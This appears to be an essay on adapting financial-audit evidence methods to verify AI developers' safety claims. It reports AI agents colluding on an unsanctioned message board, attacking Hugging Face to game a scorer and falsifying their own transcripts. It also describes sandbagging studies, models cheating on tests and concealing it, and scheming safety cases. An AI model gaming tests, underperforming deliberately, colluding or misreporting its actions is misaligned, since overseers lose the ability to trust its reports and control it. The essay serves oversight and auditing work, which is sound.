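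Auditors rank evidence mainly by who produced it and who could have changed it. Ciferi's *ISA 500 audit evidence guide* summarises the usual order, which puts independent sources above the company's own, the auditor's own work above material the company hands over, written evidence above spoken, and originals above copies. The table adapts these rules to Larkfield, starting with the weakest evidence.

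| Type of evidence | What Larkfield might offer | What Larkfield would have to do to fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned claim | A sentence in the system card saying that the threshold came before testing | Write the sentence |
| Written representation | A letter from the head of safety dating the threshold to March | Find somebody willing to sign a false statement |
| Internal document | Minutes of the March meeting that approved 65% | Backdate the minutes and rely on everyone at the meeting to stay quiet |
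| Original log | The server's record of when staff saved each version of the framework | Alter the log and every backup without leaving a trace |
| Outside record | A March email about the new threshold, held by an outside laboratory | Persuade the laboratory to lie |

A signed statement makes somebody responsible for what it says, even though it may still be false. Under ISA 240, auditors must get managers to state in writing that they have disclosed any fraud or suspected fraud they know of, including allegations from former employees. A reviewer of safety documentation could similarly ask the developer to sign a statement that it has handed over every result on a dangerous ability, including results from abandoned runs. A refusal would also be evidence under IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), the Irish version of the international standard on audit evidence.

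Under the Irish standard, asking questions is also not ordinarily enough to show that a material misstatement is absent, and a large amount of evidence may not make up for poor quality. If ten memos all take the score from one spreadsheet, the reviewer still has only one source. The international standard may soon change, as the IAASB is taking comments on its *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 500 (Revised)* (2026) until 15 December.

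An outside record is weaker evidence if its source works for the developer. IAASA distinguishes between a firm publishing property prices for anyone to use and the same firm valuing one client's buildings. Similarly, an evaluator's public benchmark is more independent than a report that the developer commissioned and could edit. Among internal sources, ICPAK's *Audit Evidence*, a manual for accountants, favours evidence from employees with no financial interest in the company. That may rule out many people at AI companies, where staff often hold shares.

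### Following a claim in both directions

Auditors check a published number by tracing it back to the original record, a procedure they call vouching. Larkfield's reviewer would ask who typed "62%" into the system card and where that person got it. The answer might lead to a spreadsheet, then a results file, and finally the record of the computing job, which shows the checkpoint, questions, settings and start time. The reviewer would count some of the answers again and look for details that don't match from one step to the next, such as a job that used an earlier checkpoint.

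Vouching rarely reveals omissions, because it starts from what the developer chose to publish. If Larkfield ran four tests and reported three, all three scores could match their records. The reviewer therefore also has to do what auditors call tracing, which means starting from a full list of tests, looking for each one in the system card, and asking for an explanation of any that are missing.

The list of tests should come from records that nobody prepared for the reviewer, such as the computing cluster's job history, invoices from the experts who wrote the questions, and contracts with outside evaluators. Suppose the cluster spent 9,000 hours on jobs labelled "biology" and the reported tests account for 7,500 of them. Crashed jobs could explain the other 1,500 hours, but so could a test that Larkfield didn't report.

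ISA 240 similarly requires auditors to get evidence that they have the complete set of journal entries, the individual records that make up a company's accounts, before they choose which to test. The IAASB mentions "top-side" adjustments, which managers make directly to the reported totals. The equivalent at Larkfield would be a score that somebody changed by hand in the draft card and that no computing job produced.

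Companies routinely delete old files, so some records are gone before a reviewer asks for them. On the first day of the review, the reviewer should ask the developer to keep all test logs, drafts and messages about the model.

### Statements, interviews, forecasts, samples and documents

Five more checks need little or no technical testing. One is to compare what the developer has told different audiences. Auditors must consider information from other sources when they look for fraud risks, and the IAASB suggests listening to a company's calls with financial analysts. At an AI developer, the reviewer would compare the system card with investor presentations, sales material, regulatory filings and answers to outside testers, noting the date and model version of each. Suppose Larkfield told an insurer in April that no model had bypassed its monitoring that year, but described a February bypass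 in its June risk report. The insurer may have defined "bypass" narrowly, or staff may not have discovered the incident until May. The reviewer would need the insurer's questionnaire and the incident ticket to find out.

ISA 240 also requires auditors to investigate inconsistent answers, including those from two managers at the same company. At Larkfield, the reviewer would separately interview the product manager, the head of biological testing, the engineer who ran the test and the editor of the framework, preferably on the same day. The reviewer would ask each of them when they first heard the 65% figure and what they knew about the score at the time. People forget dates, so a disagreement of a few days means little, but one about whether the score or the threshold came first is much more important.

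The IAASB warns that questioning managers is unlikely to reveal fraud by managers. It suggests also talking to junior staff, people outside the reporting process and the company's lawyers, with senior members of the audit team asking the questions. Interviews are less useful if the company chooses who can speak or sends somebody to listen.

ISA 240 requires auditors to look back at managers' earlier estimates, and reviewers can do the same with a developer's forecasts about its models. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) describe one such forecast in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. If a model stays below an early-warning threshold, Google DeepMind assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will not reach the dangerous level either. A reviewer can check this assumption against the next test result.

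One wrong forecast is weak evidence of bias, and the IAASB does not want auditors to condemn judgements that were reasonable when managers made them. Repeated errors in the same direction are stronger evidence. If errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, ten forecasts would all understate the risk only about one time in a thousand. In practice the errors are not independent, because a sudden jump in AI progress can make everyone's forecasts too low, so the reviewer should compare the developer's forecasts with those competitors made at the same time.

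Staff who know which records a reviewer always requests can make those records look good. To prevent this, ISA 240 requires auditors to make some of their choices unpredictable. The IAASB suggests unannounced visits, unusual timing and tests of items that seem unimportant. At Larkfield, the reviewer could pick three random days from the last quarter and watch an engineer bring up every test job from those days directly from the system, so that nobody has time to tidy the data first. The reviewer can't do any of this if the contract lists in advance every document they may see.

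ISA 240 requires auditors to investigate if something makes them doubt that a document is authentic, or suspect that somebody changed its terms without telling them, though they do not have to search every document for signs of forgery. The IAASB's examples of warning signs include serial numbers that are out of order and expected information that is missing. If an AI developer's test runs were numbered 411, 412 and 415, a reviewer would have reason to ask what happened to 413 and 414, although both may simply have crashed.

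Most programmers track changes to their code with a tool called Git, which lets them give a change any date they like. A reviewer should therefore compare that date with the server's record of when the change arrived, or with an old backup. The IAASB also suggests confirming a doubtful document directly with the third party. Larkfield's reviewer would ask the outside laboratory for its own copy of the March email instead of accepting Larkfield's.

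### The investigation at OpenAI

Investigators used several of these methods after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment for the work, but the team used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

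OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been working on hacking exercises that could not be solved as instructed, so they looked for ways to trick the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

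Some agents had falsified their own records. In at least 96 transcripts (about 7%), an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. One agent apparently ran a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST". All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, though they could not rule out more convincing ones. An agent's transcript is therefore weaker evidence than an original log usually is, unless the developer keeps the transcript somewhere the agent cannot reach.

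Wijk and colleagues also tested whether their data were complete. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated from this that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A reviewer who found all 100 transcripts could be fairly confident that the true share was above 97%. But this test cannot detect conversations elsewhere, and the agents did use other channels. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the same software. The investigators thought that plausible but did not check it carefully.

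OpenAI had chosen the first, incomplete set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the later set of 1,196, which partly overlapped with the first, it searched for every agent that had touched the board during the attack. The second method was better because it did not depend on OpenAI's idea of what an intrusion looked like.

OpenAI also set the dates that the investigation covered. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including whether the agents had concealed their actions but not whether OpenAI's staff had. The company's safeguards, its own investigation and the message boards that agents had used since May were out of scope. OpenAI said it chose 26 June as the start date because a model first gained administrator access to the software behind the board that day. The investigators had no authority to confirm this, although the date could matter a great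 deal in judging when OpenAI should have noticed the problem.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. The investigators say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also admit that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging other developers from inviting investigators, but they stand by their findings.

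Another weakness was that the AI agents that did much of the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught one. METR acknowledges that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

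### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Barrett and colleagues had far more time but almost no access. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model. They worked from public documents, except that Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

The review team used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and testing safety cases. Reviewers break the case into claims, arguments and evidence, then search each part for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt it. The aim is to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. The team first read the case independently, then mapped how the model could cause harm and wrote counterarguments.

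Google DeepMind's case concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The company argues that a scheming model could cause severe harm inside the company only if it had both situational awareness (an understanding of what it is and where it is running) and the stealth of a top human expert. Google DeepMind uses test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

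The first part of Google DeepMind's argument relies on the claim that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. The company describes the support for this claim as "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found only a short paragraph arguing that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees, with no formal threat modelling or worked examples. The sources cited for the importance of situational awareness also supported a weaker claim than the one in the case.

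The reviewers then looked for counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital cost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither disaster required stealth. The CrowdStrike example is a serious problem for the safety case because a scheming model with the right access might need to get just one bad change approved. The Knight Capital example is less convincing because the loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm.

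They had to set that threshold because Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the safety case. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's about 185,000 employees, and whether anyone had used the safety case to decide on the model's release. The company may have intended the safety case only as exploratory research, which would make some of these gaps less important.

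The review shows that outsiders can find serious flaws in an argument without seeing internal records, but not whether the test scores were accurate or whether Google DeepMind left out unfavourable results. The label "threat modelling and examples" may have misled readers about the strength of the evidence, but nothing in the review suggests this was deliberate. Barrett and colleagues praise the company for publishing an argument clear enough to criticise, and recommend that developers give future reviewers their hazard analyses and a description of the whole system.

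### Internal audit

A developer's internal auditors could have the time and access to do these checks. They can follow a test from the first plan to the published score, save a copy of the threshold on the day testing begins, and visit a team without notice. They also know which records exist, whereas an outsider may not know what to ask for.

However, internal auditors answer to the company. Managers may control their budget, their promotions and what they can examine. Reporting to the board instead of the head of research gives them more independence, but board members may also want the launch to go ahead. An internal safety committee cannot replace an audit team if it approves the decisions that need checking. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, would be checking its own work if it audited the threat models it had approved.

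Under ISA 240, outside auditors must ask internal auditors what fraud checks they have done and whether they know of any actual or suspected fraud. The IAASB also suggests asking whether managers responded properly to the internal auditors' findings. A reviewer at an AI developer should request every internal audit finding about a model, including those managers marked as resolved, and trace a few of them through to the system card.

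Critical findings deserve more weight than favourable ones, because the company had little reason to invent them. Suppose Larkfield's internal auditors reported in April that the biology testers had used weak prompts, and the company still described its elicitation as "standard" when it published the card. The report's distribution list would show who received the warning, and the reviewer could ask each recipient what they did about it. If the internal auditors found no problems, the reviewer should ask whether anyone stopped them from looking at particular teams or records.

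## Checking evaluation results and the identity of the model

A reviewer can use records to confirm that Larkfield took the 62% in its system card from a real computing job. But the reviewer has to run tests, compare outputs or examine the machines to find out whether Heron 3 would score 62% again, or whether the model in that job is the one customers now use.

### Rerunning a sample of the developer's tests

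The simplest check is to pick some of the developer's reported results at random, rerun those tests with the same model, questions and settings, and see whether the scores match. This can expose invented scores, grading mistakes, and cases where the developer reported only the best of several runs. Brundage and colleagues include this check in their second assurance level.

Suppose a system card contains 40 results, 4 of them false, and the reviewer reruns 8. The chance that all 8 are true is

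(36/40) × (35/39) × (34/38) × … × (29/33) ≈ 0.39

so the chance of including at least one false result is about 61%. This assumes that exactly four results are false, that every result is equally likely to be picked, and that the developer cannot correct anything once it knows the choice.

A rerun may fail to expose a false result. If each rerun of a false result exposes it 80% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of exposing at least one falls to 51%. The reviewer would need to rerun 17 results to have a 90% chance of including one of the four. If only one result is false, 8 reruns will include it just 20% of the time, and that result may be the one that decided the launch. It is therefore better to rerun every result that affected a launch decision and sample only from the rest.

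Honestly reported scores also vary from run to run. If Heron 3 has a 62% chance of answering any question correctly, its scores on two separate sets of 500 questions will differ by more than six points about one time in twenty. Using the same questions both times reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. A reviewer who suspects misreporting whenever a difference is this unlikely will wrongly suspect at least one of eight honestly reported results about a third of the time. After a mismatch, the first step is to compare the settings and run the test again.

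A rerun that matches the reported score shows only that the developer reported the test accurately. If Larkfield's testers used weak prompts or an early checkpoint, an exact rerun will repeat the misleading result.

### Tests the developer has not seen

Reviewers can avoid weak prompts and familiar questions by writing their own tests. A developer cannot have tuned its model to questions it has never seen. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI, a data company, wrote new arithmetic problems to match a popular public test called GSM8K. Several models scored lower on the new problems, which suggested they had partly memorised the old ones. The scores of the leading models at the time dropped little.

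It is hard to know what score to expect. Suppose Heron 3 gets 71% on a reviewer's private biology test, nine points more than on Larkfield's own test. The private questions may just be easier, which the reviewer can check by giving both tests to several other models. If those models also gain about nine points, the gap isn't evidence that Larkfield understated Heron 3's ability. If they score the same on both, Larkfield's test probably did understate it, perhaps because the testers gave the model poor instructions.

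Private tests also require readers to trust the reviewer, since nobody else can check the questions for mistakes. A second expert could inspect them in confidence. The developer can read any questions sent through its ordinary service, so a reviewer who has used that service should write new ones for the next review.

### Test questions in the training data

A reviewer who can search the training data can look directly for copies of test questions. OpenAI did this for GPT-3 in 2020 and disclosed that a bug had left some overlapping text in the data. Retraining the model would have cost too much, so OpenAI compared the model's scores on the full tests with its scores on the questions that had no overlap.

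Suppose Larkfield also reports that Heron 3 refused 95% of 400 harmful requests. A reviewer finds 300 of those requests in the training data. Heron 3 refused 297 of these but only 83 of the other 100, so 83% is probably a better estimate of how often it refuses harmful requests that were not in its training data. The other 100 might also have been harder, which the reviewer could check by trying them on other models.

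Test questions can end up in training data without anyone cheating, because public questions spread across the web and developers collect web pages in bulk. Training on examples of harmful requests is also a normal way to teach a model to refuse them. Presenting the 95% result as performance on new requests would be a misstatement, and it would be deliberate only if somebody knew about the overlap.

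A simple text search misses translations and rewordings, so finding no copies is weaker evidence than it seems. The reviewer may also have only part of the data. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the second assurance level to see subsets of it.

Test questions copied into the training data do the most harm in tests where a high score is good, such as tests of honesty or refusal. In a test of dangerous knowledge, memorised answers raise the score and make the model look more dangerous, so a developer has little reason to train on the questions.

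### Comparing the tested model with the deployed one

All the checks so far depend on the reviewer having the model that the developer released. A developer can test one version and release another, as Meta did with its leaderboard entry for Llama 4. If the reviewer can't inspect the released model directly, they can compare its answers with those of the model they tested.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a standard statistical problem. A model often gives different answers to the same prompt, so one mismatch means nothing. The reviewer instead collects *N* answers from a reference model, *r*₁ to *r*_N, and *N* from the system under test, *t*₁ to *t*_N, using the same set of prompts. The test statistic estimates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of distance between two distributions:

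MMD = [1 / (N(N − 1))] × Σ_{i≠j} [k(r_i, r_j) + k(t_i, t_j)] − (2 / N²) × Σ_{i,j} k(r_i, t_j)

Here *k*, the similarity of two answers, is the number of positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word), or zero if the answers are to different prompts. The first part of the formula measures the similarity of answers from the same system, and the second part measures the similarity of answers from different systems.

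Suppose that, for a single prompt, two answers from the same system agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, for both systems, and two answers from different systems agree at 10. The MMD is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 10, or 4. If the systems were identical, it would be close to zero. To judge whether 4 could be due to chance, the reviewer compares the reference model with itself many times and counts how often the result is at least 4. If this happens less than 5% of the time, the test flags a difference.

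Two newer methods work differently. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask each system for random numbers or strings, because each model's choices have characteristic biases. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, calculates how surprising each answer would be if it came from the claimed model. It adjusts for legitimate differences in settings, then counts the answers that are still very surprising.

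| Method | What the reviewer needs | False alarms | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Answers from both systems | 4–7%, depending on the model | Median of 77.4% for compressed or watermarked versions, with about 10 answers per prompt |
| Zhang and colleagues | A trusted source of the real model | 1.7% | Average of 85% when a substitute answers 30% of requests, for pairs of models that a pilot showed to be different enough |
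| *API-TAIL* | The claimed model's weights (the numbers that define it) | At most 6.9% on any of 26 honest services | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings when a substitute answers 10% of 200 requests; 0–42% in the other three |

The rates are not directly comparable, because the researchers worked on different problems. The averages also combine very different results. Gao and colleagues' test always detected a compressed version of Llama-3 70B, but it flagged the same kind of compression in Gemma-2 9B 6% of the time, no more often than it raised false alarms.

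In a direct comparison in *API-TAIL*, an adapted version of Gao's test detected none of the 10% substitutions. However, the comparison comes from a company presenting its own method, and the adapted test had to tolerate a much wider range of honest settings than the original. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, had already found Gao's test much weaker when a substitute handles only some of the requests.

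When Gao and colleagues tried their method on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, 11 gave different answers from Meta's published weights. Each check cost less than a dollar. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, and all its services passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say Together did not see the research before publication.

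Cai and colleagues point out that the same model can give noticeably different outputs on different serving software, so a flagged difference does not mean that somebody swapped the model. When Zhang and colleagues compared companies offering the same model, they flagged 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute these flags to real differences in compression and software, so there may be no fraud in any of the 14.

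Most of the important system cards describe models whose weights are secret, so a reviewer usually cannot run the model on their own machines. *DiFR* (2025) explains that Gao's test needs only text samples from the two models being compared. A reviewer could save answers from the tested checkpoint during the review and compare them with the public product's answers after launch. The product's hidden instructions and filters would also change its answers, so the developer would have to let the reviewer sample the checkpoint with the product's settings. If the answers still differ, the next step is to ask for the list of changes since testing, because developers often update models for ordinary reasons.

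### Measuring outside the official test

Even when evaluators test the right model, the results may show only how it behaves during official tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known example from another industry. US regulators certified new cars in a laboratory, using driving patterns that every manufacturer knew in advance, and Volkswagen's cars passed.

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. They were working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, and reported their results in 2014. The two Volkswagens emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, though both met it in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so the instruments and the driving were unlikely to explain the Volkswagens'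 results.

The road test showed the gap but not its cause. Volkswagen at first blamed technical faults and unexpected driving conditions, and recalled cars for repair. California's regulator then tested repaired cars and found they still exceeded the limit. In September 2015, after regulators refused to approve the next year's models without an explanation, Volkswagen admitted that its software recognised the official test and fully controlled emissions only during that test, so the cars would have passed again if regulators had rerun it.

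An AI reviewer can use the same approach by giving a model tasks that resemble ordinary use, at times and in formats the developer does not know beforehand, and comparing the results with the official scores. A competitor's model can serve as a comparison, as the BMW did. If both models do better on the ordinary-looking tasks, the tasks are probably easier. If only Heron 3 does better, Larkfield needs to explain the difference.

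The comparison is less reliable than it was for cars, because the instruments measured the same gases in the laboratory and on the road, whereas two sets of AI tasks may measure somewhat different abilities. Filters in a public product may also block dangerous questions, so a low score may show only that the filters work. To measure the model's own ability, the reviewer needs the developer's permission to test the same model without the filters.

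### Low scores and their causes

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognised the test, but when an AI model underperforms in a test, it may be unclear whether anybody intended it.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well reviewers can detect underperformance. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic and FAR.AI, an AI safety research group. One team prepared five models, two of which scored below their real ability under some conditions. A second team had 160 person-hours to find those two. It missed one of them and wrongly suspected all three others, so it classified only one model correctly, while tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, the team classified two correctly.

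This doesn't give a general detection rate, because the study involved few models and one team of detectors. The first team was also trying to fool the detectors, as a malicious developer might, and Taylor and colleagues think accidental underperformance could be easier to detect. But the result is a good reason to distrust a reviewer who claims to have ruled out underperformance by reading a model's answers.

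Further training was more useful for measuring ability than for detecting underperformance. Training on a correct example of the task was enough to restore the full performance of both weakened models. It sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so a higher score after training does not prove that the earlier one was artificially low. Taylor and colleagues still recommend that developers use this kind of training in their tests. A reviewer can ask for the score after training and use it to judge how dangerous the model is, without knowing why the original score was lower.

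A reviewer cannot tell from a low score alone who, if anyone, is to blame for it. The model may lack the ability, or it may have held back. The testers may have given it poor instructions. A failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge may have left the knowledge hidden, or somebody at the developer may have deliberately trained the model to do badly. The reviewer needs training records, staff messages and interviews to find out which of these happened.

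### Cheating and the limits of transcripts

A model can also score higher than it should by breaking a test's rules. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, a model has to break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters, and the rules limit how it may do so. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports how often models broke those rules. It defines cheating as using an action that is outside the task's scope or explicitly forbidden to reach the goal by an unintended route. The definition does not require an intention to deceive.

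All five models that AISI checked, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat at least some of the time, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. AISI searched the records of the models' reasoning and actions with an AI monitor, which it had checked against examples that people had identified. Because the monitor could miss cases, AISI treats the rates as lower bounds. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter as well as ability.

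In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

Successful cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. In a test of dangerous abilities, this overstates the danger, so cheating is less likely than underperformance to lead to an unsafe launch. Cheating is more serious when the developer uses the score as evidence of safety, for example to show that a model can reliably find flaws in other models' work.

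AISI warns mainly against relying on what models write about their own conduct. When it asked models whether they had done anything suspicious or forbidden, they did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Their chains of thought were also unreliable, since models often cheated without mentioning it there, and some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. A reviewer who searches only the written reasoning for signs of cheating would miss many cases.

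Transcripts are still useful, because they usually record actions as well as reasoning. AISI still reviews transcripts both by hand and with automated tools for all the ability tests it publishes. To the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected its published results, but it warns that these methods may become less effective as models improve. The investigators at OpenAI also found agents that falsified parts of their own transcripts. It is therefore safer to check important actions against records that the model cannot change, such as network logs kept on a separate system.

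Evaluators should tell readers how they treated the cheating they found. If a model solved 50 of 100 tasks and cheated on 10 of those, its score is 50% if the evaluator accepts those 10 answers, 40% if it counts them as failures, and about 44% (40 out of 90) if it leaves those tasks out. Each choice can be reasonable, but a developer that sees all three scores before choosing a rule can pick the rule that gives the most convenient score.

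### Accounting for computing power

None of these tests can reveal a model that the reviewer does not know about. But training a large model takes a lot of computing power, so a reviewer can look for undisclosed training through compute accounting, which compares the computing power available to the developer with the amount it says it used.

Suppose Larkfield owns 10,000 AI chips. Over 90 days they could run for 21.6 million chip-hours. Larkfield's records account for 20 million chip-hours of training, testing and customer use, leaving 1.6 million unexplained. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and works at 40% of that speed, the chips could have done about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in the unexplained time.

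California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 43 times as much, so the missing hours were too few to train such a model from scratch. But they could easily have been enough to give an existing model extra training in biology, which might matter more for safety. Compute accounting is therefore better at ruling out a secret large model than a secret change to a known one.

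Idle chips, repairs and crashed jobs could also explain the gap. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company that can't account for its computing power may not fully understand its own activities, or may be trying to mislead its auditors. To tell these explanations apart, a reviewer can pick some of the unexplained hours at random and ask for the machine records from those times.

Compute accounts can balance and still be wrong if the list of machines is incomplete or the description of a job is false. Chip suppliers' invoices, cloud contracts and electricity bills help the reviewer check the list, because outside companies also hold copies. To check the descriptions, the reviewer has to open a sample of jobs and see what they ran. Brundage and colleagues concede that compute accounting is technically hard, and that auditors at the lower assurance levels will probably have to take claims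 about computing power on trust.

### Tamper-evident logs and hardware attestation

Compute accounting and the checks on dates both depend on logs that nobody has rewritten. In a tamper-evident log, software gives each entry a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the entry and the previous hash. If someone changes an entry, its code changes, and so does every code after it. An outsider who kept a copy of the latest code can then see that the log no longer matches.

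If Larkfield had sent its latest code to an outside laboratory every evening, it could not have backdated the 65% threshold without the change showing. But the log would not prove that staff had recorded every test, or that their entries were true when they wrote them.

Hardware attestation can show which model a machine is running. Some recent chips have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that shields the program and data inside it from outside interference. The hardware can produce a signed statement identifying the software and model it has loaded. If the model's identifying code in that statement matches that of the model the reviewer tested, the two are the same. This is much stronger evidence than a statistical comparison of answers, and it can reveal a substitute even if the two models behave almost identically.

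The protection seems to slow the model by a manageable amount. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on a single Nvidia H100 chip with and without it. The protected chip produced about 3% less text per second with 64 requests at once and about 15% less with a single request, though commercial services usually handle many requests together. These figures are from 2025 and don't show how much a very large model spread across many chips would slow down.

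Attestation requires the reviewer to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the developer. It covers only the machines that take part, so the reviewer still needs a complete list of where the model runs. Developers also have to agree to use it and give reviewers a way to check the codes.

For their highest assurance level, Brundage and colleagues propose taking apart a sample of the chips to look for tampering. Current practice is far from that. They describe a trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that used protected areas on Nvidia chips to keep both sides' material confidential during testing. As of January 2026, the trial had covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

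## Collusion and the insiders who reveal it

Reviewers catch many false statements by comparing two sources, such as a test log and an engineer's account of the test. This works only if the sources are independent. If two checkers each miss 20% of false results and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of false results will get past both. But if the checkers have secretly agreed to approve a particular false result, it will get through, and readers will trust it more because two people signed it.

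Collusion is secret cooperation between people who are supposed to check one another. It can happen among a developer's staff, between a developer and its reviewer, or among several developers.

### Who colludes with whom

Suppose the product manager, the test engineer and the editor of the safety framework at Larkfield, the invented developer, agree to say falsely that the 65% threshold was set before the model's first test score. The reviewer interviews them separately, and all three give the same date in March. Separate interviews can expose one liar, but here the matching answers make the lie look well supported. The reviewer has a better chance of exposing it by asking questions the three are unlikely to have rehearsed, such as who else was in the room and what else they discussed, and by checking records that none of them controls.

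The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly surveys its members about frauds they have investigated. In its 2024 *Report to the Nations*, the median loss was several times larger when three or more people took part than when one person acted alone. Groups can get around controls that would stop an individual, though large frauds may also need more people.

Collusion between a developer and its reviewer defeats the check that readers trust most. An evaluator might leave out a bad result in return for another contract. Auditors normally rank outside evidence above a company's own, so the false report would carry more weight than anything Larkfield could write. Comparing the evaluator's report with the system card would not reveal the omission, since the two would agree, so somebody else would have to repeat the test.

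Developers can also collude, as carmakers have done. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler paid no fine because it had revealed the arrangement. The case did not concern cheating on emissions tests, but a regulator who compared the three companies' cars might have concluded that cleaner exhaust was impractical.

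AI developers could agree to drop a test that made all their models look dangerous. A reviewer who used competitors' system cards as a baseline would then see nothing unusual. No public case shows developers doing this, and shared habits are a much simpler explanation when several cards omit the same detail. Developers also have good reasons to agree on common tests. A reviewer can guard against a secret agreement by checking the cards against the tests that government or university researchers consider necessary.

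### Dependence without an agreement

A reviewer can be biased towards a developer without any secret agreement. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators watch what they say so that developers will invite them again. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing much the same, and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes him describing evaluators as "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies.

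Repeat business is the most familiar source of this pressure. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares AI evaluators with the agencies that rated bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond sellers could in effect shop around for the rating they wanted, so an agency that was too strict lost customers.

Working for free does not remove the problem, because a developer can also withdraw access. METR took no payment for its investigation at OpenAI, but it could not have done the work without OpenAI's permission. Government testers can be in a similar position. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under agreements with developers, and the Tech Policy Press opinion piece *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that the Center is not independent of industry influence.

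A developer that controls what a reviewer publishes can mislead readers even if the reviewer is honest. If the developer can remove one finding in ten, it can remove the worst one and leave a report in which every sentence is true.

These arrangements usually appear in a contract that the reviewer could publish, whereas people who collude have something to hide. An evaluator that changes "serious weakness" to "weakness" because it hopes to be hired again next year is showing poor judgement under pressure. If Larkfield's manager had promised it the next contract in exchange for the change, that would be collusion. The sentence misleads readers either way, but they can allow for a dependence they know about.

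Evaluators can have other loyalties too. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people consider advanced AI a grave danger. Any bias from these ties would probably make an evaluator more likely to exaggerate a danger than to hide one. A developer that suspects such bias can, like a sceptical reader, have somebody else repeat the work.

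### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to make dependent auditors more truthful comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Gujarat required certain industrial plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high readings risked losing the client.

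Working with the regulator, the researchers divided 473 plants at random. They left 240 under the old rules and made four changes for the other 233:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not pick a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, set high enough to cover proper measurements.
- They sent independent engineers to measure the pollution again at a random sample of about a fifth of the sites. Auditors knew about the rechecks but not which of their readings the engineers would pick.
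- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

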